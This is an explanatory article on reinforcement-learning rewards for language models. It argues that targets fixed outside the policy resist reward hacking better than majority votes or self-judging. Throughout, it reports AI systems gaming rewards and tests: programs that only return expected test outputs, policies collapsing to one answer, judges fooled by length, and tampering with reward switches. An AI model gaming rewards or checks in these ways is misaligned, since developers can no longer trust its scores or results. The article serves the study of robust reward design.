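# Why rewards computed against fixed external text resist hacking better than model-generated targets

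## Rewards, reference texts and reward hacking

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers usually train it first to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing, then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Many rewards come from comparing the answer with a target, which is the text, answer or verdict that an output has to match or satisfy to score well. A target can be something a person wrote before training began, such as the next sentence of a book, or something the model itself produced. With either kind of target, a model can learn to raise its score without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A fixed text from outside the model seems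 to leave less room for it.

### Next-token prediction and log-likelihood

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Take a document that reads "Mary works in a hospital. Mary is a ...", and suppose that among all documents with this opening the next word is *nurse* in 50 per cent, *doctor* in 30 per cent and *therapist* in 20 per cent. (The figures are invented, and each word counts here as one token.)

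During training the model receives the true next word, and its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, shift so as to give that word a higher probability. The quantity that training raises is the log-likelihood: the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave *nurse* a probability of 0.5 and the document continues with *nurse*, the log-likelihood is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If the document continues with *therapist*, which the model gave 0.2, it is about −1.61. The best possible value is zero, for a model that was certain and right. For a longer passage the model scores each token given everything before it, and the scores add up:

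log P(x₁, x₂, ..., x_T) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + ... + log P(x_T | x₁, ..., x_T₋₁)

The logarithm is for convenience, because the probability of a whole passage is a product of many numbers below one and quickly becomes too small to handle. Over many documents about Mary, a model gets the highest average log-likelihood when its probabilities equal the real frequencies, so a well-trained model ends up close to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

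### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Unlike next-token prediction, reinforcement learning doesn't need a text to imitate, only a way to score attempts. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, because they treat it as something that chooses outputs to earn reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as guess-and-check. The model makes guesses, a reward function evaluates them, and the model then trains on its own guesses with the ordinary next-token objective, weighted by reward. Training therefore still increases the log-likelihood of text, but the policy now writes that text.

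The most prominent family of algorithms for doing this descends from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt and sample a group of G outputs from the current policy. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question.
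2. Give each output a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. Turn each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation: A_i = (r_i − mean) / std.
4. Adjust the parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Then sample again from the changed policy.

Suppose 16 attempts at a maths problem are rewarded 1 if correct and 0 if not, and four are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.9, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

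PPO, an older method, estimates the expected reward with a second trained model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model. An output's advantage then depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs sampled from the same prompt, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than the alternatives.

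GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain by changing an output's probability. A penalty discourages drift from a reference model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. This penalty can be quite weak. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a penalty weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move far from its starting point over the 10,400-step run.

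In that same run, the prompt told the model to write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between the right markers, but not on what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on a 2024 US high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the chains of thought grew much longer. In the version of GRPO that rewards only outcomes, every token of an output, including the reasoning, receives the same advantage, so the update strengthens whatever preceded a correct answer, whether or not it helped.

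Tsilivis and colleagues isolated part of this mechanism in a small experiment. They trained a model to compute the parity of 50 bits, which is whether the string contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples worked out the answer bit by bit, and the rest stated it directly. After next-token training alone, the model's most likely response was short and no more accurate than chance. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100 per cent within a small number of examples. When sampled at random, the model had already been producing long, correct solutions about a quarter of the time, and because these earned reward more often than the short guesses, training made them more frequent. Any habit that scores above the group average will spread in the same way, whether or not it reflects good reasoning.

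### Reward hacking

Developers want something they cannot measure directly, such as correct code or honest advice, so they train on something they can measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true objective as r* and the measured reward as r̃, and describes reward hacking as training that shifts probability towards outputs that raise r̃ while degrading r*. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a simple example from Baker and colleagues (2025), in which a model is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests. The model earns the same reward whether its program solves the problem or merely returns the expected outputs for those tests.

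DeepSeek-AI uses "reward hacking" a little more loosely, to mean high reward without real alignment with what people intended. This sense is more useful for comparing targets, because if a policy earns full marks without getting better at the task, the reward has failed even if nothing got worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) optimised policies against a learned reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. A larger "gold" model served as the judge. As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the learned model's score kept rising.

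Researchers call this reward-model overoptimisation, and later work has measured how far more data can delay it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human-style comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The formula closely fitted their tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Once K passes log M, further optimisation gains nothing. More data helps only slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 41 per cent.

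DeepSeek-AI encountered this problem while training against a learned model of helpfulness, when the reward rose but performance on the programming-contest site Codeforces fell. It therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. For mathematics, code and logic, it avoided learned reward models altogether and used rules instead, such as comparing the output with the known answer. However, a rule that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

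### Two ways to reward a guess about Mary

Rewards can come from many sources. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists human feedback, trained judges, predefined rules, knowledge bases, tools such as compilers, and the model's own criticism of its outputs. For the sentence about Mary, two sources are enough to show the relevant difference.

One option is to check the policy's guess against the document. The policy reads "Mary works in a hospital. Mary is a ...", perhaps reasons for a while, and guesses the next word. It earns 1 if the guess matches the word that actually follows and 0 otherwise. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) reward next-token guesses in essentially this way, in a method they call reinforcement pre-training. Suppose the next word is *nurse* in 50% of documents, and two other words follow in 30% and 20%. A policy that starts out guessing in proportion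 to these frequencies earns an average of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. Training pushes it towards always answering *nurse*, which earns 0.5 on average. As long as the policy sees only the opening, no amount of reasoning can raise the average above 0.5, because half of the documents continue with something else.

The other option computes the reward without the document. The policy samples 16 guesses, and each guess that agrees with the most frequent one gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. *TTVS* (2026) states this majority-vote rule most simply, following Zuo and colleagues (2025), who proposed it for questions without a supplied correct answer. A typical first group might contain *nurse* eight times, *doctor* five times and *therapist* three times. The eight *nurse* guesses get the reward, so *nurse* becomes more likely and appears more often in the next group. The average reward rises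 from a little over 0.5 to 1.0, at which point every guess is *nurse*.

In this case both rewards lead to the same policy, and a policy that always answers *nurse* is right about half of the documents under either of them. The majority-vote reward nevertheless gives it a perfect score. The gap grows if the policy starts from a mistaken belief. Had it begun by answering *doctor* most often, the comparison with documents would have pulled it back towards *nurse*, while the majority vote would most likely have driven it on to *doctor* every time. The average rewards for a few possible policies look like this:

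| What the policy answers | Comparison with the document | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three words at their true frequencies | 0.38 | a little over 0.5 |
| Always *nurse* | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Always *doctor* | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Always *banana* | 0 | 1.0 |

Majority voting is still worth trying because it can improve a model's reasoning without any correct answers to train on, provided that the model's most frequent answer tends to be right. Wang, Wang and colleagues identify two sources of error in a majority-vote target. Sampling error shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows, but no number of samples can correct a policy whose most likely answer is wrong. For questions with two possible answers, they proved that if the policy is right with probability at most ½ − γ, a majority of m samples is wrong with probability at least 1 − exp(−2mγ²). If the policy is right 40 per cent of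 the time, the chance of a wrong target is at least 29 per cent with 17 samples, 73 per cent with 65, and 99.99 per cent with 501. Taking more votes makes the wrong target more stable, and a large majority for a wrong answer can look as trustworthy as one for the right answer.

GRPO handles both rewards in the same way. Each is 1 or 0 for agreement with a single word, and a short rule can compute either one without a learned judge. Yet agreement with the policy's own most likely word is much easier to exploit than agreement with the word in the document.

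## What makes a target external to the policy

The policy cannot change the next word of a document about Mary, but it does determine its own most frequent guess. Many real rewards are harder to classify because the policy may be able to change some of their components but not others.

### Four parts of a reward

A reward of this kind has up to four parts: a target, a comparator, a scorer and a baseline. The comparator is the rule or model that determines how well an output matches or satisfies the target, such as a test of whether two words are identical. Some rewards also use a scorer, a model whose probability for the target serves as the reward. For example, the policy might write a few lines of reasoning, and the reward is the log-likelihood the scorer assigns to the real next passage given that reasoning. The baseline is what the training algorithm subtracts from each reward before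 it updates the policy. In GRPO, this is the group's average reward.

The policy can affect these parts in three ways. Its outputs may change a part during the same round that produces the reward. Its weights change after every round, which changes any part that uses the current policy. Its outputs may also end up in data that developers later use to train the policy, its successor or a judge.

When the target is the next word of an existing document, none of these routes changes the target or the equality test, and there is no scorer. The baseline, which is the group's average reward, does rise as the policy improves, but the policy cannot exploit this. GRPO subtracts the same average from every reward in the group, so the outputs keep their ranking and the advantages always add up to zero. A scorer that shares the policy's weights is a more serious problem than a moving baseline, because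 training can then raise the reward by changing the scorer.

Unlike a comparison with a document, a majority vote takes its target from the policy's own answers. In the group with eight guesses of *nurse*, five of *doctor* and three of *therapist*, the target is *nurse*. If two of the *nurse* guesses had been *doctor* instead, the target would have been *doctor*, by seven votes to six.

A reference-free judge, meaning a model that grades an answer without seeing a correct one, combines the target and the comparator. The target is a favourable verdict, and the judge reaches its verdict only after reading the policy's output. The policy can therefore influence this target even if the judge's weights never change.

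### A causal definition

A target is external to a policy when no causal path leads from the policy's outputs to the target's content. The test is whether the target would read the same whatever the policy had written, even after accounting for indirect effects.

Causal influence diagrams give the test a precise form. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define such a diagram as a graph without loops, whose nodes stand for an agent's decisions, its utilities (the quantities it maximises) and other features of the situation. Apart from the arrows into decisions, which mark what the agent knows when it decides, the arrows show direct causal influence. The two rewards for the guess about Mary look like this:

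- Document: guess → reward ← next word in the document
- Majority vote: guess → most frequent guess → reward, together with guess → reward

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, its decision could change its utility through X alone. They proved that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Every target has a path to the utility, because the reward depends on it, but no path runs from the decision to an external target.

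Training is a loop, and these diagrams don't allow loops, so we draw the rounds in sequence. The outputs of round one lead to a weight update, and the updated policy supplies the votes for round two. Influence through the weights then appears as an ordinary path from earlier outputs to later targets. Influence through future training data is a longer path of the same kind.

The same paper uses the theorem to fix a reward. A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks can earn more by changing its users' opinions, for example by making them more emotional and so easier to predict. The paper proposes rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user's preferences would predict, so that changing a user's opinions earns nothing. The policy cannot change this frozen model as it can change the user, but the model's predictions still depend on the posts it receives,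 and a policy can overoptimise a learned predictor just as Gao, Schulman and Hilton's policies overoptimised a learned reward model.

Diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). For example, a diagram of a vote among ten thousand samples has an arrow from each sample to the result, although a single sample hardly ever decides it.

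That paper also distinguishes reward tampering from gaming, which an external target doesn't prevent. In its grid world, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area and leave the rocks alone. Two switches on the grid determine whether diamonds and rocks count as +1 or −1, and the best policy for a standard agent is to set both to +1 and collect everything. In another version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The first trick changes the reward function and the second changes the information that reaches it. Everitt and Hutter's group call both "reward tampering". In gaming, the agent leaves the reward process alone and finds behaviour that it rewards too highly, as when an agent writes a program that merely returns the expected outputs for a known set of tests.

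The closest formal counterpart to the definition is in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which studies agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If both parents would give the same answer, asking only reveals a fact, and the learning process is "uninfluenceable". If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can determine its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

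A target is external only if the policy can't influence it in any individual case, even if the influence would average out to zero. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess program that plays white or black on the toss of a coin and earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program may swap the reward so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. With or without the swap, there is a one-half chance that the program will be rewarded for a white victory. But after the swap, the program earns the reward by losing on purpose, which is far easier than winning.

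Even where a path exists, training may not exploit it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study such shifts, which are changes that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They built a predictor that guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so zero is the best guess for both. However, a guess above 0.5 for one of them, though poor in the current round, makes the other easier to predict in the next round by removing its randomness.

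Predictors almost never learned this trick under ordinary gradient training. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many predictors in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the predictors often learned to sacrifice the current guess, although the performance measure was the same. Moving the predictors between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own bad guesses, largely fixed the problem in this experiment but not in a simulated news recommender. A developer who launches many training runs and keeps those with the highest reward is running something close to this outer loop, so a path that looks harmless within one run may matter across several.

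### Fixed, human-written, correct or hidden

People often describe a trustworthy target as fixed, human-written, correct or hidden from the model. None of these is the same as being external.

A frozen judge is fixed, but its verdicts are not external to the policy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics with their own verdicts as the reward, and had the frozen original judge grade the wrong answers. During training, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65 to 89 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44 to 93 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. By contrast, tomorrow's midday temperature is external even though it is not yet fixed when a forecaster writes, because no forecast will change it.

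A target written by a human is not necessarily external to the policy. If an annotator produces the reference answer by correcting the policy's draft, the reference depends on that draft. A target can also be external without a human author, as with a calculator's answers to a list of sums.

An answer key is external to the policy even if it contains a misprint, and a policy that trains on it will learn the misprint. A majority vote among the policy's own answers is usually correct on easy questions, but it is not external. A target can therefore agree with the truth nearly all the time when developers evaluate the reward early in training and still drift later.

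The result of a majority vote is hidden from the policy while it writes its answers, but it isn't external, because those answers determine it. A document pasted into the prompt is external but not hidden, so the policy can copy it, which is a form of leakage. Held-out text, which the developer withholds until the policy has finished writing, is meant to be both external and hidden.

### Forecasts that change the event

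A forecast can change the event it describes, whereas the text of an old document is already fixed. Performative prediction is the study of models whose forecasts have this effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a driving route recommended as the fastest, which becomes congested because so many people take it. A prediction is "performatively stable" if it fits the outcomes that follow when people act on it.

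*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) simulates investors and customers reacting to published forecasts of company profits. A company that would earn f without a forecast earns 0.7f + 0.6o when the forecaster publishes the prediction o. If f = 6, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, so the forecast is too low. A forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so it is exactly right. If the reward is accuracy against the resulting profit, the best policy is to announce 10.5.

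Such self-confirming answers also arise beyond this example. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always efficiently find accurate predictions of social events, regardless of how the predictions influence those events, and that these predictions are often undesirable. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of foresight when the forecaster can influence the outcome.

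Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, in what they call an erasure event E, the answer goes to an automatic checker instead of to people. The checker waits for the true outcome F and scores the answer o against it. In all other cases people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing. The reward is

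R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true expectation. The best answer is E(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the prediction. Because nobody reads it, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o, which means that no choice of answer can shift the target.

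In the simulation, the oracle's error in erasure events fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, since it predicts 6 for a company that then earns 7.8. Its answer is correct for the case where nobody reads it, and whether that is useful depends on the question. The design also needs a checker that the oracle cannot manipulate and an outcome that can be measured. To score a forecast of whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to try the treatment even when the answer is erased. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the second answer may influence the outcome used to score the first oracle.

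*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that erases answers only in the oracle's planning model, so no real answers need to be erased. The protection then depends on how that model represents a world without the answer. A document that existed before training offers the same protection more easily, because its author cannot have read the policy's output.

### Earlier copies, votes and machine-written web pages

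Suppose developers freeze a copy of the policy, let it answer every training question once, and use these answers as targets. Although a model generated them, the targets are external by the causal test, because nothing the policy writes afterwards can change them. They keep any mistakes the frozen copy made, but further training can't add new ones. For example, if the frozen copy wrongly answered *doctor* for Mary, a policy that always says *doctor* earns 1 and one that always says *nurse* earns 0. A policy that always says *banana* also earns 0, whereas it would have earned full marks under the majority vote.

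*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes earlier methods that trained on majority-vote labels in a single round. These methods improved performance, but the offline labels limited the gains. The paper's own method, Self-Rewarded Training, recomputes the vote from the current model at every iteration, so the labels can improve along with the model, but the model's outputs can also change its targets. Generating targets from a copy of the policy that developers refresh every few hundred steps is a middle case, because the policy's outputs still affect the targets, but after a delay.

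When a vote follows the current policy, how strongly the policy influences it depends on the time span. Wang and colleagues' analysis of majority votes holds the policy constant within each update, and over that span the target behaves like an ordinary label that may be wrong. Between updates the target moves, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same self-reinforcing loop that would have driven the policy to *doctor*. Unlike the trick in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, this loop doesn't require the policy to give up present reward, so ordinary training follows it without an outer loop.

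In one run with Qwen3-4B-Base, *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the accuracy of the majority-vote labels rose briefly and then collapsed to zero. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that one mathematics-specialised model remained stable under majority voting, while the other models tested failed under long training.

Text from the web is the hardest case, because language models now write much of it. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. One page in ten showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In samples from 2026, the detector flagged about 9 per cent of pages on .com domains, 4.6 per cent on .org and around 1 per cent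 on .edu and .gov.

Detector errors are probably too few to explain the trend, since the same detector flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from the first half of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a separate count by the firm Graphite, which covers only articles and listicles of at least 100 words. In that count, the share of primarily AI-generated pieces reached 48 per cent within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at around half since early 2025. Graphite's figure is higher partly because it excludes other kinds of page.

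Within a single training run, a page written by an earlier model is still an external target, for the same reason as the frozen copy's answers. Over several generations of models it is not, because one model's outputs can become web pages that serve as targets for its successor. A policy that learns to predict such pages is partly learning to predict other models, possibly its own predecessors, so a high score is weaker evidence that it understands the world or human writing. Developers could use only text from before late 2022, which is the least likely to be machine-written, but the policy is more likely to have memorised older text, which would leak the targets.

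### Which parts the policy can move

In the table, "yes" means the policy can change the part itself. A part marked "no" may still be easy to fool. The last column assumes GRPO for designs that don't have their own training algorithm.

| Reward design | Target | Comparator | Scorer | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess checked against the next word of an existing document (Dong and colleagues) | No | No | None | Yes |
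| The same, with recently published web text | Not within a run; across model generations, yes | No | None | Yes |
| Final answer checked against a known answer (*DeepSeek-R1*) | No | No | None | Yes |
| Code checked by tests | No, unless the program can edit the tests | No, with the same proviso | None | Yes |
| Log-likelihood of a real passage under a frozen scorer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Log-likelihood of a real passage under the policy itself | No | No | Yes, through the weights | Yes |
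| Answers that a frozen copy wrote in advance | No | No | None | Yes |
| Majority vote of the current policy (*TTVS*) | Yes, through outputs and weights | No | None | Yes |
| Frozen reward model or judge (Gao and colleagues) | Yes, the verdict depends on the output | No | None | Yes |
| Policy as its own judge (Zhou) | Yes, through outputs and weights | Yes, through the weights | None | None |
| Real clicks on recommended posts | Yes | Yes, through the users' opinions | None | Yes |
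| Clicks that a separate, frozen model predicts | Yes, the prediction depends on the post | No | None | Yes |
| Published forecast checked against the outcome | Yes, if people react to it | No | None | None |
| Counterfactual oracle (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | No | No, if the checker is secure | None | None |

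## The argument that external targets are harder to exploit

The case for external targets rests on an argument about expected reward. Preventing the policy from changing the target doesn't automatically make a reward safer, because a policy can exploit even a part of the reward that it can't change.

### The premises

1. For a prompt x, the target y follows some distribution P(y | x). The comparator g(o, y) gives a reward to each pair of output and target, so on average an output o earns V(o) = Σ_y P(y | x) g(o, y).
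2. If the target is external, neither the policy's outputs nor its weights affect P.
3. The policy can then raise its average reward only by choosing outputs that fit P better under g. The average can never exceed the largest V(o), which is the ceiling of the reward.
4. If the policy generates the target, P depends on the policy. Training can then raise the reward by changing the target as well as the output.
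5. The easiest change is usually to make the target predictable. If the policy always gives the same answer, that answer becomes the target and earns full reward, whether or not it is right.

Replacing a model-generated target with an external one therefore removes a way to earn reward that requires no knowledge of the world. This makes the reward harder to exploit, but fitting P under g may still be a poor substitute for the task the developer cares about.

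Research on scoring forecasts has long relied on the same assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

When a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even a reward designed for honesty can favour a false report. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule does this in some cases, including some where exactly one accurate forecast exists. In one of its examples, a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability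 p, the true probability becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so announcing 10, 60 or 90 per cent is exactly accurate.

Suppose the newspaper's forecaster is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. Announcing a 10 per cent chance of a bank run scores −0.33 on average. The highest-scoring announcement is about 97 per cent, which averages −0.25 and makes the true probability about 94 per cent. The forecaster therefore does best by making a bank run very likely and slightly overstating its probability. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper scoring rules can give experts an incentive to manipulate the world with their predictions.

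### The ceiling for Mary's job

In the example about Mary, the ceiling of the exact-match reward is the average of 0.5 that a policy earns by always answering *nurse*.

The log score, which is the log-likelihood used as a reward, has a ceiling too. The policy does best by stating the true frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which earns

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm. A policy that gives each word a probability of one third earns −1.10. An overconfident one that states 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 earns −1.26.

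In general, a model's expected loss equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*). Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is to an ideal reader, and for Mary it is 1.03 nats. The policy can reduce the divergence to zero but cannot change the entropy.

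If the policy's own answers replace the document, both ceilings disappear. Under a majority vote, any constant answer earns 1.0. If the reward is the log-probability of a word the policy itself samples, a policy that is certain of its next word earns 0 nats, the highest possible log score, whatever that word is.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training on correct answers with training on majority votes. The share of samples that agreed with the most common answer rose much faster with majority votes, but the faster rise did not improve accuracy.

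Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a small Qwen model on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The model's majority answers were almost all wrong from the start. During training, the share of samples giving the most common answer approached 100%, while accuracy on the validation problems fell to zero.

Researchers have proposed safeguards, such as intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards reduce the bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

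### Reward above the ceiling

A ceiling can also help the developer detect problems. If a policy's average reward stays above it over many documents, either the policy has more information about the target than the prompt should reveal, or the comparator is accepting answers it shouldn't. To catch the comparator's mistakes, the developer has to calculate the ceiling for the intended comparison. For example, if a careless check accepts any guess that contains the right word, the answer "nurse, doctor, therapist" earns 1.0 on every document, twice the highest average that single guesses can earn.

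Leakage raises the reward in a similar way. Suppose one prompt in ten accidentally contains the next word. A policy that copies it there and answers *nurse* elsewhere averages 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Over 100 documents, 0.55 is within the normal range of chance, but over 1,000 it is about three standard errors above the ceiling. However, a policy that copies the leaked word and otherwise answers *doctor* averages only 0.37, so a reward below the ceiling does not rule out hacking. With a majority vote, the reward can never exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling is already the maximum.

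The main difficulty is that nobody knows the ceiling for real text. In classification, the equivalent is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) note that a model with a lower error rate than this may have overfitted the test set. They estimate the Bayes error from probabilities instead of single labels, for example by asking many people to label the same image. This is rarely possible for text, because a long passage usually occurs only once, with one continuation, so there are no frequencies to count. Asking many people to write a continuation would measure how they write, and the document's author may write differently.

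Language models can put an upper bound on the entropy, but detecting cheating would require a lower bound. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) explain in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that a model's average loss can only overestimate the entropy. A policy that beats the best existing model could therefore be cheating or just be a better predictor. The paper also reports that the loss on web text kept falling slowly as the models read more context, up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss did seem to level off. The ceiling thus depends on the genre and on how much the policy has read.

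Ravanbakhsh and Ngo's team tried to estimate the entropy by extrapolating from the losses of models of different sizes. For web pages collected in August 2026, their best estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of this range is the loss of the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

For a passage of 1,000 bytes, the ceiling on the log score would then lie between −334 and −260 nats. A policy could use leaked text to beat DeepSeek's model by 70 nats per passage and still be within this range. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) say in *Know Your Limits* that accurate entropy estimates from standard language models are currently computationally infeasible. They propose a different architecture that estimates the entropy of each token.

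Another approach is to build tasks for which the highest legitimate score is known. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model that follows them should pass none of these tasks, so every pass reveals a shortcut. With one expected value changed per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent of those that asked for a single function.

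Zhong and colleagues had to check this ceiling, and they discarded 8.8 per cent of the one-value changes to the software-project tasks because either the original solution or an empty one still passed. A developer could set a similar ceiling for text by inserting random digits, since reasoning cannot predict a random digit more than one time in ten on average.

### An exploitable comparator

The output with the largest V(o) may be one that nobody wanted, like the list of three jobs. An external target does not prevent this, so a lot depends on the comparator.

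Dong and colleagues, who reward guesses at the next token of a document, write that their rule-based reward "inherently minimizes the risk of reward hacking" associated with learned reward models. They did not test this claim. Their experiments measure how well the policy predicts text and performs on other tasks, and an appendix compares several versions of the matching rule by performance alone.

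The claim is plausible for the reward Dong's group use, because checking whether two short strings match gives a policy little to exploit. But a simple rule doesn't prevent hacking in general. A majority vote is also a simple rule, and a policy can satisfy it by always giving the same answer. Taking the target from a real document isn't enough either. An earlier method, Quiet-STaR, rewards reasoning that helps predict the next token of a real document, and Dong's group say it is prone to hacking by policies that repeat the target token in their reasoning.

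A cleaner test would keep the comparator the same and change only whether the policy's reply is compared with a fixed text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues came close to this in *Echo-N1* (December 2025), where they trained a companion chatbot to give empathetic replies. Their comparator was WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that they had fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse replies. In one version, the reward was WorldPM's raw score for the policy's reply. In the other, WorldPM compared the reply with a fixed reference answer, and the reward was the estimated probability that the reply was better.

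The reference delayed the start of hacking from around 3,000 samples to around 4,000, but didn't prevent it. In both cases, the reward shot up as the replies became much longer, though with the reference it rose more smoothly until then.

The likely cause was a length bias in WorldPM. The better replies in its training data tended to be longer, and a fixed reference can't correct that bias. The policy also earned reward for beating the reference, not for matching it, so the reference didn't cap the reward below 1. If WorldPM scores longer replies higher, a reply can beat the reference just by being longer.

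Some of the delay may not have come from the reference, because adding it also changed the reward from a raw score to a probability. Turning that probability into a yes or no delayed the hacking as well. The references were polished answers written by another model, not ordinary human text. The result therefore supports external targets only modestly.

WorldPM picked the better reply in 98 per cent of test pairs, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. The team's own judge, which reasons before comparing a reply with a reference, scored 93 per cent on a stricter test that required it to choose correctly with the two replies in either order. Yet training against that judge, together with a second one for human-like style, was stable.

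### Other paths to the target

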